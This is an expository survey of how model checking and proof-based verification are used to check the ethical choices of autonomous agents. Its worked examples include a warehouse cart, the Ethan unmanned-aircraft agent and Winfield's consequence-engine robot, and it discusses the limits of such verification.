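# Model checking and proof-based verification of ethical decisions by autonomous agents

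## What it means to verify that an agent chooses ethically

Machine ethics is the study of ethical reasoning by computers. Much of it concerns autonomous agents, which are programs, often inside robots or vehicles, that make decisions and act on them without a person in control. Some of those decisions help or harm people, so designers may want more assurance than a long series of successful tests can give. One source of assurance is formal verification, which means showing mathematically that a formal description of the system satisfies a requirement written in logic, called the specification.

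There are two main ways to verify that an agent chooses ethically. Model checking automatically explores every run of a finite model of the agent. Proof-based verification uses rules of inference to derive the required property, or the agent's own decision, from a logical description. Both methods are older than their use in ethics. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), traces proofs about programs to the 1960s and model checking to the early 1980s. Model checking was first used successfully on hardware and communication protocols.

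### Agents that reason about right and wrong

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how ethics enters their behaviour. An ethical impact agent only has effects that matter ethically, like a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine checks the account and hands over the right amount, though nothing in its program represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent holds general principles, applies them to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit ethical agents, since machines might never become full ones.

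The border between implicit and explicit ethical agents is not firm. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) allows that it may sometimes be a matter of degree. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) draws it in a different place, holding that an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it. An explicit agent must be partly unpredictable. Observers have a theory that identifies the ethical actions and predicts the agent's behaviour better than any rival theory, but nobody can guarantee that the agent will take one of those actions. By this definition, proving that a cleaning robot never pushes a toddler downstairs would show that the robot is an implicit agent. The paper accepts this, and its examples of implicit agents include a 2016 system for unmanned aircraft that Slavkovik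 had worked on.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, stay closer to Moor. They count an agent as explicit if it considers right and wrong as part of its decision process, even if the result is predictable. This definition suits verification better because an engineer can inspect a decision process, and because it leaves open whether the agent's compliance can be guaranteed. The reason they give for verification is that explicit agents are not full moral agents, so whoever develops or deploys them is responsible for making sure that their reasoning is ethical.

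Many of the agents in this literature are BDI agents, programs that explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions as data and use them to choose actions. A belief is a statement about the surroundings, usually from a sensor; a desire is a goal; and an intention is a course of action the program has committed to.

Suppose a delivery cart in a warehouse finds a worker kneeling in the corridor. It has three plans. It can back up, which only takes time, if the corridor behind it is clear. It can detour through a storeroom, where it may break stock, if the door is open. Or it can squeeze past the worker, and perhaps hurt them, if the gap is wide enough. Its designers have given it an ethical policy, which is a set of ethical principles and a ranking of how bad it is to violate each. The policy has two principles, "do not hurt people" and "do not damage property", and ranks hurting people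 as worse. So the cart backs up if it believes the corridor behind it is clear. Otherwise, it takes the detour if it believes the door is open. It squeezes past only if it believes both other routes are blocked.

An agent's explicit beliefs make it possible to verify why it acts as well as what it does. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has a wrong belief about the limit with a car that speeds because it believes that nothing else will avoid an accident. The two look the same from outside. In their tutorial *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis say that they verify what the system chooses given its beliefs, not what effect it has on the world. If the cart's sensor reports a shut door as open, the cart will choose the detour and run into the door, but the verification of its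 choices will still be valid. Fisher and Dennis typically rely on testing for the control system that handles movement and sensing, because the physical environment can vary endlessly.

### Model checking

A model checker works on a finite model, M, which consists of a set of states, a relation that lists which states can follow which, and a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state. In the cart's model, a state is a snapshot of what the cart believes about the way behind, the door and the gap, and which plan it has chosen, if any. Three yes-or-no beliefs give eight starting states. In seven of them at least one plan is possible, so the cart moves to a new state in which it has chosen a plan, and stays there. In the eighth, no plan is possible and the cart stays in its starting state. This gives the model fifteen states. A run is an endless sequence of states in which each is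 an allowed successor of the one before. This model has eight runs, one from each starting state.

Requirements on runs need a way to talk about time. Temporal logic supplies it with a few operators, of which two do most of the work. G p, "always p", is true of a run if p holds in every state along it. F p, "eventually p", is true if p holds in at least one. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then", two reasonable requirements on the cart are:

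G (squeeze → (¬clear ∧ ¬open))

F (back ∨ detour ∨ squeeze)

The "always" formula means that whenever the cart has chosen to squeeze past, it believes that the way behind is not clear and the door is not open. The "eventually" formula means that the cart eventually chooses some plan. The notation M ⊨ φ means that the property φ holds in the model M, which for formulas like these means on every run. The "always" formula holds on all eight runs. It is an invariant, a property that must hold in every state the agent can reach. The "eventually" formula fails, and the model checker prints a counterexample, a run that breaks the requirement. In this run, the way behind is blocked, the door is shut, the gap is too narrow, and that state repeats forever. Clarke and colleagues report that some people use model checking only for its counterexamples.

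An "always" requirement alone is often too easy to satisfy. Fisher and colleagues point out that an automated air traffic controller could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. Designers therefore need to pair a safety property (nothing bad happens) with a liveness property (something good happens). Some temporal logics also distinguish what happens in all futures from what happens in at least one, so a designer can require, for instance, that the system can be restarted from every reachable state.

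To test the property "eventually the cart chooses a plan", the model checker builds a small automaton that accepts only runs on which the cart never chooses. It then steps the model and the automaton forward together, looking for a run that belongs to both. Any such run is a counterexample, and if the search finishes without finding one, the property holds. In program model checking, the tool explores the agent's actual code instead of a separate model, following one branch, then backtracking to try the next. This removes the risk that the model differs from the program, but Fisher and Dennis say such checks on agent programs take minutes or hours, compared with seconds for ordinary model checkers.

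State explosion is the chief difficulty. Each component added to a model multiplies the number of possible states, so n components with m states each can have mⁿ combined states. Ten carts that move independently and have fifteen states each give more than 570 billion. Data also add states, since a counter of n bits has 2ⁿ. According to Clarke and colleagues, listing states one by one may be adequate up to about a million. Symbolic methods, which store large sets of states as compact formulas, raised the figure to 10²⁰ for some systems and later beyond 10¹²⁰. No technique avoids state explosion in the worst case, on the standard assumption that the complexity classes P and PSPACE differ. The other remedy is abstraction, which makes the model smaller by removing detail. If a property of all runs holds in a properly built abstract model, it also holds in the original. However, a counterexample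 in the abstract model may be spurious, so the tool has to test it against the full system.

### Proof

Proof-based verification starts from a logical description of the agent, ψ, and aims to show ⊢ ψ → φ, which means there is a proof that anything fitting the description has the property φ. A proof is a list of formulas in which each line is a premise or follows from earlier lines by an inference rule. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets us infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q".

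The cart's description contains the line squeeze → (wide ∧ ¬clear ∧ ¬open). The proof of the safety requirement starts by assuming that the cart squeezes past. By modus ponens, the gap is wide, the way behind is not clear and the door is not open. Another rule allows one part of an "and" to be dropped, which leaves ¬clear ∧ ¬open. The assumption therefore gives squeeze → (¬clear ∧ ¬open), which holds at every moment because the description does. This proof avoids checking eight cases separately. If the description begins with "for every cart", the same few lines cover a fleet of any size, whereas a model checker needs a finite model or a special argument that reduces the general case to a finite model.

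Finding a proof and checking one are very different jobs. A theorem prover searches for proofs or helps a person build them. The search can branch enormously, because many rules apply at each step and most don't help. A proof checker takes a finished proof and tests whether each step follows an allowed rule, which is a mechanical process that always ends. The contrast matters to the logicians Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, whose agents act on conclusions that the agents have proved. The two logicians and Dennis set out rival positions in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues. There, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe verification as little more than matching each inference to a permitted pattern.

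Proof-based verification requires a lot of skill. Clarke and colleagues recall that a short program might require a long proof and that manual proofs did not scale to large programs. Software now does part of the work, and it can replay a stored proof when the system changes, so a person only has to deal with the steps that broke. Even so, Fisher and colleagues rate theorem proving as the formal method that demands the most experience. They add that debugging is difficult because the tool gives no automatic counterexample when a proof attempt fails, and the user has to work out why it failed.

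When a formula contains only yes-or-no facts, a program can always decide whether it is valid (true whatever the facts are), if need be by trying every combination. First-order logic adds "for every" and "there is", which a designer needs for a rule about every person a robot may meet. Every valid formula of first-order logic has a proof, and a systematic search will eventually find it. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide validity for all such formulas. If a formula is not valid, the search may run forever. Logicians call such a logic semi-decidable. Someone who has waited an hour for a proof cannot tell whether it will arrive in another minute or does not exist.

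### Obligation and permission

The formulas so far describe what the cart does. Deontic logic adds a vocabulary for what it ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists among its subjects the permissible, the forbidden and the obligatory, and what follows from statements about them. The operator O stands for obligation: O p reads "it ought to be that p". P p reads "p is permitted", and the standard system defines it as ¬O¬p, meaning that there is no obligation to the contrary. A forbidden p is one for which O¬p holds. (Many authors write F for "forbidden", which invites confusion with the temporal F.)

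Standard deontic logic includes the principle O p → P p, so whatever is obligatory is also permitted. This means O p and O¬p can never both hold, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that real dilemmas contain conflicting duties. The logic omits the principle O p → p because agents sometimes break their obligations. With that principle, every obligation would be fulfilled by definition, and the logic could not be used to check whether a robot does what it should.

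Bringsjord and Govindarajulu use a richer operator that takes a context, an agent and an action, so O(χ, a, α) means that agent a is obligated to do α in context χ. An inference rule might let the agent derive this formula whenever a human has commanded a to do α, and a checker can then confirm that the agent applied the rule correctly. A model checker can handle duties without such an operator if the designers translate each duty into a temporal property of the agent's choices. The cart's "always" formula, for example, expresses a prohibition this way.

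### Three questions about an ethical choice

Dennis and Fisher explain why "the agent always does what is right" cannot serve as a specification. People disagree about cases such as whether a bystander should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and small changes in how the case is described shift their answers. Without an agreed answer, there is nothing to verify the agent's choice against. Researchers can instead ask three questions, and it is easy to answer one of them and claim to have answered another.

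Verification in the strict sense means establishing whether the program follows its ethical theory, and both model checking and proof can do this. For theories that rank options, the property to establish is usually that the agent always picks the least bad option by the theory's own measure, which the cart does.

Verification checks that a system meets a requirement, while validation checks that the requirement itself, here the ethical theory or the ranking, is the right one. The cart's policy does badly on validation. With another cart behind it and the storeroom door shut, the cart will squeeze past a kneeling worker, as its verified policy allows, when it could have waited. Nobody gave it a plan for waiting, and no property covered that option. Sifakis, in his part of the lecture with Clarke and Emerson, notes that software can automatically check whether a set of requirements is consistent,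 but that there is no consensus on what it would mean for requirements to be complete. Formal tools still help, though people have to supply the right answer. Dennis and Fisher take scenarios in which people agree on the right action and use a model checker to see whether the agent selects it under every variation.

A proof can show that a particular action is permissible or obligatory given the agent's current beliefs and principles. Moor suggested judging robots by the justifications they offer for their decisions, and a proof is an unusually checkable justification. However, it covers only one choice and is only as good as its premises. Nallur and colleagues include Dennis's warning that people have to encode the ethical knowledge an agent reasons from, and they can get it wrong even when every step of the reasoning is correct. If the cart has no information that a second worker is on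 a ladder in the storeroom, it can prove the detour permissible and still injure someone.

### Before deployment or during operation

Offline verification takes place before the agent is deployed. Online verification, also called run-time verification, takes place while it operates, usually before it acts. Model checking and proof can each be done offline or online, although the best-known ethical work divides roughly into offline model checking and online proof. The program proofs of the 1960s, for example, were offline, because a person proved the code correct before anyone relied on it. Dennis and Fisher suggest that an agent that learns its users' values and stores them as explicit rules could use online model checking to re-verify its ethics against standard scenarios while in use.

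Fisher and colleagues use "runtime verification" in a narrower sense, to mean a monitor that compares the current run with a temporal formula, and they call it the only formal technique that can run during deployment. Agents that construct proofs as they run are a counterexample, at least if deriving a decision counts as verifying it. A monitor examines one run and may not detect a violation until the harm is done, so Fisher and colleagues consider it unsuitable for properties that must never fail.

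Timing also determines who has to deal with a failed check. Offline, a designer can spend a week on a counterexample or a stuck proof. An agent that checks its options before acting has to handle the failure itself, in much less time. If it must move within two seconds and the prover is still searching, it needs a fallback that someone chose beforehand, and that fallback needs verifying as well.

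## An unmanned aircraft choosing where to land, checked by model checking

Ethan is a BDI agent that controls an unmanned aircraft, and its developers checked its ethical choices offline with a model checker. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) had already described a prototype, with three flight scenarios and the run times of the checks.

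The project grew out of work on certification, the process by which a regulator decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly. In *Formal Methods and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues had checked a control system against part of the Rules of the Air, the UK regulations that pilots follow. But people expect a human pilot to break the rules if necessary to save a life, and a program that contains only the rules has no basis for doing so.

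### How Ethan gets its plans

In normal flight, Ethan follows plans from a library supplied by programmers. The developers assume that these plans are ethical because they have already been verified to follow the Rules of the Air. Ethan reasons about ethics only when no plan in the library applies or when the plans that apply have failed.

Ethan then sends an external planner its current goal and a list of the ethical principles relevant to the situation. The planner returns new plans, each annotated with the principles it might violate. Ethan ranks the plans and carries out the best one. If that fails, it rules that plan out and tries the next. The planner has no access to Ethan's ranking of the principles. The developers chose this arrangement to keep the policy private, but it also helps verification because the ranking stays inside the program that the model checker examines.

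The check did not include the planner. For the prototype, the developers wrote a fixed set of answers for each scenario. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that other builders of ethical machines had mostly taken similar shortcuts. They used very simple methods to assess each situation, or supplied the facts ready-made, and concentrated on the reasoning that followed.

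Ethan also differs from the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for military aircraft. The governor is a separate component that blocks any plan it classes as unethical. A veto is little use to an aircraft that has to land, since every landing site may be bad. Ethan's principles are soft constraints, which it may violate when it has no better option.

### Ranking the plans

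Dennis and Fisher restate the 2016 paper's definitions. An abstract ethical principle has the form Eφ, where φ is a formula built from yes-or-no facts. Eφ means the agent considers it unethical to cause ¬φ or allow it to happen. If φ is "no person comes to harm", an aircraft violates the principle whether it steers or drifts into a crowd.

An ethical policy is a pair, Pol = ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ ranks every pair of them, with ties allowed. Eφ₁ > Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is less bad than violating φ₂. Each policy also contains a dummy principle, Eφ₀, which always holds and comes before all the others in the order, so that violating any real principle is strictly worse than violating none.

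The policy for the emergency landing has four principles: do not harm people (f₁), do not harm animals (f₂), do not damage yourself (f₃) and do not damage property (f₄). Their order is

f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁

so the aircraft should sacrifice property first and people last.

Someone has to specify what counts as a violation in each situation. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. For the prototype, the developers wrote a separate list for each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing. Each list ranks concrete outcomes by number, with higher numbers for worse outcomes. This works if the developers know every phase in advance and the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two phases overlapped, one list might rank φ₂ as worse than φ₁ and the other might rank φ₃ as worse than φ₁, and Ethan could not compare φ₂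 with φ₃.

Let nₖ(p) be the number of principles of rank k that plan p violates. Of two plans p and q, the more ethical is the one with the smaller number at the highest rank k where nₖ(p) and nₖ(q) differ. If the numbers are the same at every rank, the plans are equally ethical.

One of the 2013 scenarios shows the rule at work. The aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right, and there are runway lights on both sides. Damage to the aircraft itself has rank 1, hitting airport hardware has rank 2, hitting people has rank 3 and hitting a manned aircraft has rank 4. The planner offers three routes:

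- Going straight on risks one violation, at rank 4.
- Turning right risks two, at ranks 1 and 3.
- Turning left risks two, at ranks 1 and 2.

At rank 4 Ethan rules out going straight on, and at rank 3 it rules out turning right, so it turns left. If it had counted violations without ranking them, it would have flown straight on into the manned aircraft.

Under this rule, no number of violations at a lower rank can outweigh one at a higher rank. Dennis and colleagues say they consider only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly, and the annotations don't include probabilities. A slight risk of injuring one person therefore counts the same as a near certainty of killing twenty.

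### Four places to land

In the emergency landing described by Dennis and Fisher, the planner may offer up to four plans:

- E: land in an empty field, which violates nothing.
- R: land on an empty public road, which risks damaging infrastructure and violates f₄.
- L: land in a field with overhead power lines, which also violates f₄.
- P: land in a field with people in it, which violates f₁.

Any of the four may be unavailable, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations with at least one plan in them. The comparison rule gives these choices:

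| Plans available | Plan chosen |
|---|---|
| E, ER, EL, EP, ERL, ERP, ELP, ERLP | Empty field |
| R, RP | Road |
| L, LP | Field with power lines |
| RL, RLP | Tie between the road and the field with power lines |
| P | Field with people |

Dennis and Fisher used a model checker to go through the combinations and confirm that the aircraft behaves as people would want. For example, it lands on the road only if no empty field is available, which is written in temporal logic as G (road → ¬field_available).

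The policy gives no reason to prefer either plan in the two tied combinations. The program will still do something, such as take the first plan on its list, but that choice has no ethical basis. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) uses much the same comparison rule in a small program that reports such ties as "underdetermination". A person can then make the decision or add a principle that separates the options. Drechsler and Plump object to arbitrary tie-breakers because these make the result look more certain than it is.

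This tie comes from coarse annotations, not a real dilemma. The 2013 version of the scenario has a longer list of principles. In that version, landing on the road and landing in the field with power lines both violate a rank-4 principle against damaging critical infrastructure and a rank-2 principle against flying low. But landing in that field also violates a rank-3 principle against hitting objects on the ground, so the road is the better option.

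The four plans also leave half of the policy untested, because none of them endangers an animal or is annotated with damage to the aircraft. The developers could swap f₂ and f₃, or rank harm to animals as worse than harm to people, without changing any row of the table. The check is exhaustive for the listed plans, but the policy may have to rank others.

### Running the real program

Ethan is a language for writing agents, and it extends a BDI language called Gwendolen. Its developers used the MCAPL framework, which has two main parts. The first is a toolkit for writing interpreters for agent languages. An interpreter is a program that reads and carries out other programs, and Ethan's is written in Java. The second is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker adapted from Java PathFinder, which checks Java programs.

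Webster and colleagues had tried both ways of model checking an aircraft's decisions. They first wrote a separate model of a simple control system and checked that model with SPIN, a standard model checker. Then they wrote a more advanced system in Gwendolen and checked the agent program itself in AJPF.

Checking a program directly requires a way to make it follow every possible path. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) explain in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that this is feasible for Java because Java programs run on a virtual machine, a layer of software that executes their instructions. Java PathFinder uses a modified virtual machine that can steer the program through all its possible executions.

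For an agent, much of the branching comes from what its sensors might report. Engineers first analyse the agent's program to find which perceptions can affect it. The model checker then explores every combination of those perceptions, without simulating weather or terrain. Some of these combinations could never occur in reality, and including them increases the number of states, but a property that passes the check holds whatever the sensors report.

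If the engineers know that certain combinations cannot occur, they can state this as an assumption and use it to prove further properties. They can also model check the agents in a group one at a time, then use the results as premises in a deductive proof about the whole group.

### Beliefs instead of outcomes

A safety requirement on the whole aircraft might be G ¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". To verify that, engineers would have to model the physical world, and the result would depend on assumptions buried deep in the model. Dennis and colleagues replace the requirement with

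G B ¬bad

where B means "the agent believes". They read this as saying that the agent never believes that something bad happens. In the same way, F good, "something good eventually happens", becomes F B good. For Ethan, the aim is to show that it never knowingly picks a worse plan than it has to.

Taken strictly, B ¬bad requires the agent to believe that nothing is wrong, not just to lack a belief that something is wrong. In Ethan, the two conditions can amount to the same thing. The program for lining up on the runway has a rule that all is well if the agent does not believe the brakes have failed. Like many logic programs, it treats anything it cannot establish as false. So if the brake sensor breaks and reports nothing, the agent will conclude that all is well.

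### What the model checker established

The 2013 checks used a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air tell Ethan to turn right, so it does, but the intruder keeps coming. Ethan has no other plan in its library, so it calls the planner. Four principles are relevant:

- φ₁: obey the rule about turning right (rank 2).
- φ₂: obey the 500-feet rule (rank 2).
- φ₃: do not collide with objects on the ground (rank 3).
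- φ₄: do not collide with aircraft (rank 4).

The planner offers three options. A left turn violates φ₁, an emergency landing risks violating φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄, and a return to base risks violating φ₄. Ethan turns left. If the intruder matches the turn, Ethan returns to base, because the emergency landing is equally bad at rank 4 and worse at rank 3.

AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, which covered every case in which each plan might succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues verified four properties:

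G (B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

G (B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

G (B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

G (B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

concern(φ) means the plan Ethan has selected violates φ, and others_violate(L) means every plan Ethan has not yet tried violates at least one principle on the list L. Together, the formulas mean that if Ethan's plan violates a principle, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

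These four properties do not quite establish that Ethan picks the best plan. If a programming error made it choose the emergency landing when it could still return to base, every formula would still be true, because the return to base violates φ₄, which is on all four lists. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can close this gap.

The formulas would detect a different kind of mistake, and the 2013 paper contains an example. Its printed code for the brake failure gives the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. The text gives the correct order, so this is probably a slip in the listing. As printed, though, the code would send the aircraft straight on into the manned one. A formula like the fourth one above would fail, because its list states the intended order independently of the program. But the four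 properties covered only the intruder scenario.

AJPF's specification language could describe an agent's beliefs but had no terms for ethical concepts, so the developers made Ethan store extra beliefs about which plans it had tried and which principles those plans violated. They call this undesirable because beliefs added only for verification could change how the program runs. They also leave open how well the approach scales. At the speed they report, checking a million states would take about five days.

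### False beliefs and missing plans

As with the warehouse cart, a false belief does not invalidate the verification. If Ethan's camera misses some people lying in long grass, Ethan will land in the field it believes is empty, and every verified property will still hold. The same is true if the planner fails to list an empty field nearby and Ethan lands on the road, because a plan counts as available only if the planner has listed it. Dennis and colleagues leave the physical effects of each action to a separate analysis of the control system.

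They justify this division on the grounds that the agent replaces a pilot, while engineers often already trust the control system underneath. The main question is then whether the agent would decide as a human operator would, given the same information. This is a reasonable test of a pilot's judgement, but a pilot can also doubt the information, and Ethan's ranking has no way to represent doubt. If the planner does not annotate a plan with "harms people", the ranking treats the plan as harmless to people, even if the planner hardly examined the field.

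### Adding the human commanders

Ethan makes its decisions alone, but many unmanned aircraft work with people who can overrule them. Abeywickrama, Cirstea and Ramchurn (2023), in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, include such people in their model. In their case study, two teams search a disaster area. "Bronze" commanders watch the video from the aircraft and can take manual control, "silver" commanders set the tasks from a base station, and a planning agent works out routes. The largest model has 11 agents.

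The model checker was MCMAS, which is designed for systems of several agents. Each agent, human or machine, has its own local states and a rule that determines its next state from its current state and the current actions of all the agents. The agents' local states together make up the state of the whole system. Requirements can refer to what agents know and to what happens in all possible futures or in at least one.

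To describe an ethical dilemma, the engineer lists the possible actions, gives each action a one consequence, c(a), and gives each consequence a whole number, u, for its moral value. Negative numbers mean harm. The study uses two principles to decide which actions are permissible:

- Utilitarian: action a is permissible if u(c(a)) ≥ u(c(b)) for every available action b.
- Do no harm: action a is permissible if u(c(a)) ≥ 0.

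Abeywickrama and colleagues describe an aircraft above a packed football stadium with its battery about to run out. It can crash into the stadium, or climb and hit a small passenger plane. Both actions harm people, so the do-no-harm principle permits neither. The utilitarian principle always permits at least one action, because some action must have the highest value. Each action has only one consequence, so this principle depends only on the order of the values. It therefore works like Ethan's ranking when each plan violates a single principle.

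The study also covers disputes over control, which Ethan's policy does not address. For instance, a commander may ask for manual control, or an aircraft may be about to crash into something the team badly needs.

When a requirement fails, Abeywickrama and colleagues use the counterexample to explain to the engineer why the model does not allow an action. When a requirement holds, there is no counterexample, so they use simulation instead. The engineer picks a starting state, steps through the possible successor states and sees which actions the model allows in the dilemma.

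These explanations help with debugging a design but are less informative about ethics, because each one ends at a number the engineer entered. The study suggests taking such numbers from codes of conduct or safety regulations, but a code that forbids flying over crowds does not establish whether endangering a stadium is worse than endangering a passenger plane.

According to the paper itself, the work on Ethan applies model checking to an implementation, while this work applies it to a design. Someone still has to show that the aircraft's software matches the model. Modelling the human commanders is a harder problem, because the model contains only the behaviour the engineer has given them, and a tired commander may act differently.

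### Deontic labels on an aircraft's moves

Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), adapt an aircraft example from the 2016 Ethan paper but bring in the ethics at a different stage, labelling actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden before the model checker starts. An algorithm first connects every state of the model to every other. It then replaces each transition that involves a forbidden action with a loop, so that the aircraft can only stay where it is instead of making the forbidden move.

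In Ghosh and Smith's model, an unmanned aircraft has to taxi past obstacles, such as support vehicles and buildings, and take off. It is obliged to move forward into take-off if nothing is in the way, and forbidden to turn right at a point where an obstacle stands. They ran six queries in the model checker NuSMV. One was EF take_off, which is true if there is at least one path on which the aircraft eventually takes off. Increasing the number of obstacles from 3 to 40 raised the time for this query from about 60 to about 74 milliseconds, and the time for the slowest query from 102 to 116 milliseconds.

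Ghosh and Smith conclude that the method scales. However, they add each new obstacle as another stretch of path, which probably only adds to the number of states. The experiment does not test several vehicles moving independently, which would multiply the number of states. Drechsler and Plump cite a 2026 chapter in which Ghosh and Smith extend their approach to changing surroundings and several agents.

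The queries contain no obligations or prohibitions. Five of the six test only whether some path exists, so a positive result for EF take_off shows that the aircraft can take off without a forbidden move, but not that it will. The model also treats every prohibition as absolute. An aircraft on a taxiway can avoid a forbidden move by staying where it is, but one running out of fuel in the air has to come down somewhere. If every possible landing would violate some principle, it needs a ranking like Ethan's to choose between them.

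## A robot that keeps a person from danger, with its ethical governor checked in advance

Ethan's developers listed in advance which principles each plan might violate. A robot that moves among people has to keep working this out for itself, because the people keep moving. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and his colleagues built a robot that simulates each action before taking it. Winfield then worked with two of Ethan's developers, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, to put the robot's ethical component into a form that a model checker could examine.

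### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the component that runs the simulations a consequence engine. It contains a model of the robot, its surroundings and anyone else moving in them. For each action the robot could take next, the engine runs the model forward and records what happens to the robot and the person. The robot's software then scores these outcomes for danger and applies a short ethical rule to the scores.

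In the example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. A safe outcome scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the robot goes ahead right and blocks the person's way. A governor that could only veto harmful actions might forbid the collision and let the person fall. If the person will fall in regardless, the scores are equal and the robot chooses an action that keeps it safe.

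### One person at risk, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the person. The hole was a 60 cm square marked out in software, which only A could detect. Both robots had collision avoidance, so A could rescue H by driving close enough to make it swerve. Winfield (2025) points out that the score of 4 for a collision stood for this swerve, and that the robots did not collide.

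The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed. The engine restarted every half second, which gave it time to simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to follow some 30 actions for ten seconds each. Each action was a drive to a point on a grid. The program chose among them by adding up numerical functions that drew A towards its goal and, more strongly, towards any robot in danger, rather than by using the if-then rule directly.

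On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When one H-robot headed for the hole, A intercepted it every time. The researchers then added a second H-robot, placed so that A would detect both dangers at about the same time. In 33 runs, A rescued both H-robots 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times.

Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains the 14 failures. A had time to save one robot, but it started towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned, and reached neither. He calls this dithering. The engine kept no memory from one half second to the next. This helped A correct prediction errors as it approached H, but also let A abandon a rescue it had begun.

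The researchers deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two people, because they thought such a rule needed ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason not to rank the people, but a weaker reason to let the robot change direction halfway, since a rule such as "finish the rescue you have started" favours nobody in particular.

### Rewriting the selection step

The trials showed how often A succeeded from certain starting positions, but they could not show that A would always make the choice the ethical rule requires. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore rewrote the engine as a small agent program for AJPF, the model checker used for Ethan.

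The new engine first uses a simulator to predict the outcomes of each available action, then filters the actions. S(h, a) is the total severity of action a's predicted outcomes for actors of type h. The engine keeps the actions with the lowest S(human, a), and from those it keeps the ones with the lowest S(robot, a). The robot's ordinary controller then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. In the example above, the totals for the person are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so only "ahead right" passes the first filter.

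Dennis and colleagues first checked the engine on a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had an even chance of moving towards the hole. Using AJPF, they confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. They could not confirm that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. They did confirm a weaker property for each person, that if the robot believes the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen in.

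The researchers had not necessarily expected this to hold for both people, since the robot might have to choose between them. It held because the hole blocked the robot's way to the second person whenever both set off at once. They also exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculated that the first person never fell in and the second did so with probability 0.71875. These figures are very different from the e-puck results, mainly because the robot on the grid could cross the whole arena in one step.

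So the researchers removed the grid and checked the engine alone. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the person falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the person has a collision, or the robot has a collision. Each action therefore had 16 possible sets of outcomes, which gives 16⁴ = 65,536 cases for the four actions together. AJPF verified that the engine selects an action it predicts will make the person fall in the hole only if every other action would do the same. It also verified that the engine selects an action it predicts will make the robot fall in only if every other action would do the same or harm the person.

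These results depend on having only one outcome of each kind. Dennis and colleagues added up severities so that the engine would minimise the number of people harmed. But with the 2014 scores, three low-speed collisions with people total 12 and one person falling into the hole scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall rather than bump into three. The check could not detect this because its environment never gave an action more than one human collision. Ethan's ranking avoids the problem by comparing the most serious violations first.

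The rewritten engine is also closer to the rule in the 2014 paper than to the program that drove the e-pucks, and that program was still unverified.

### Asimov's laws as a test code

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, 2019) aimed to narrow the gap between the robot's program and the model. They moved the ethical choice into a governor written with BDIPython, their own Python library for BDI agents, and wrote software that automatically translates such a governor for AJPF.

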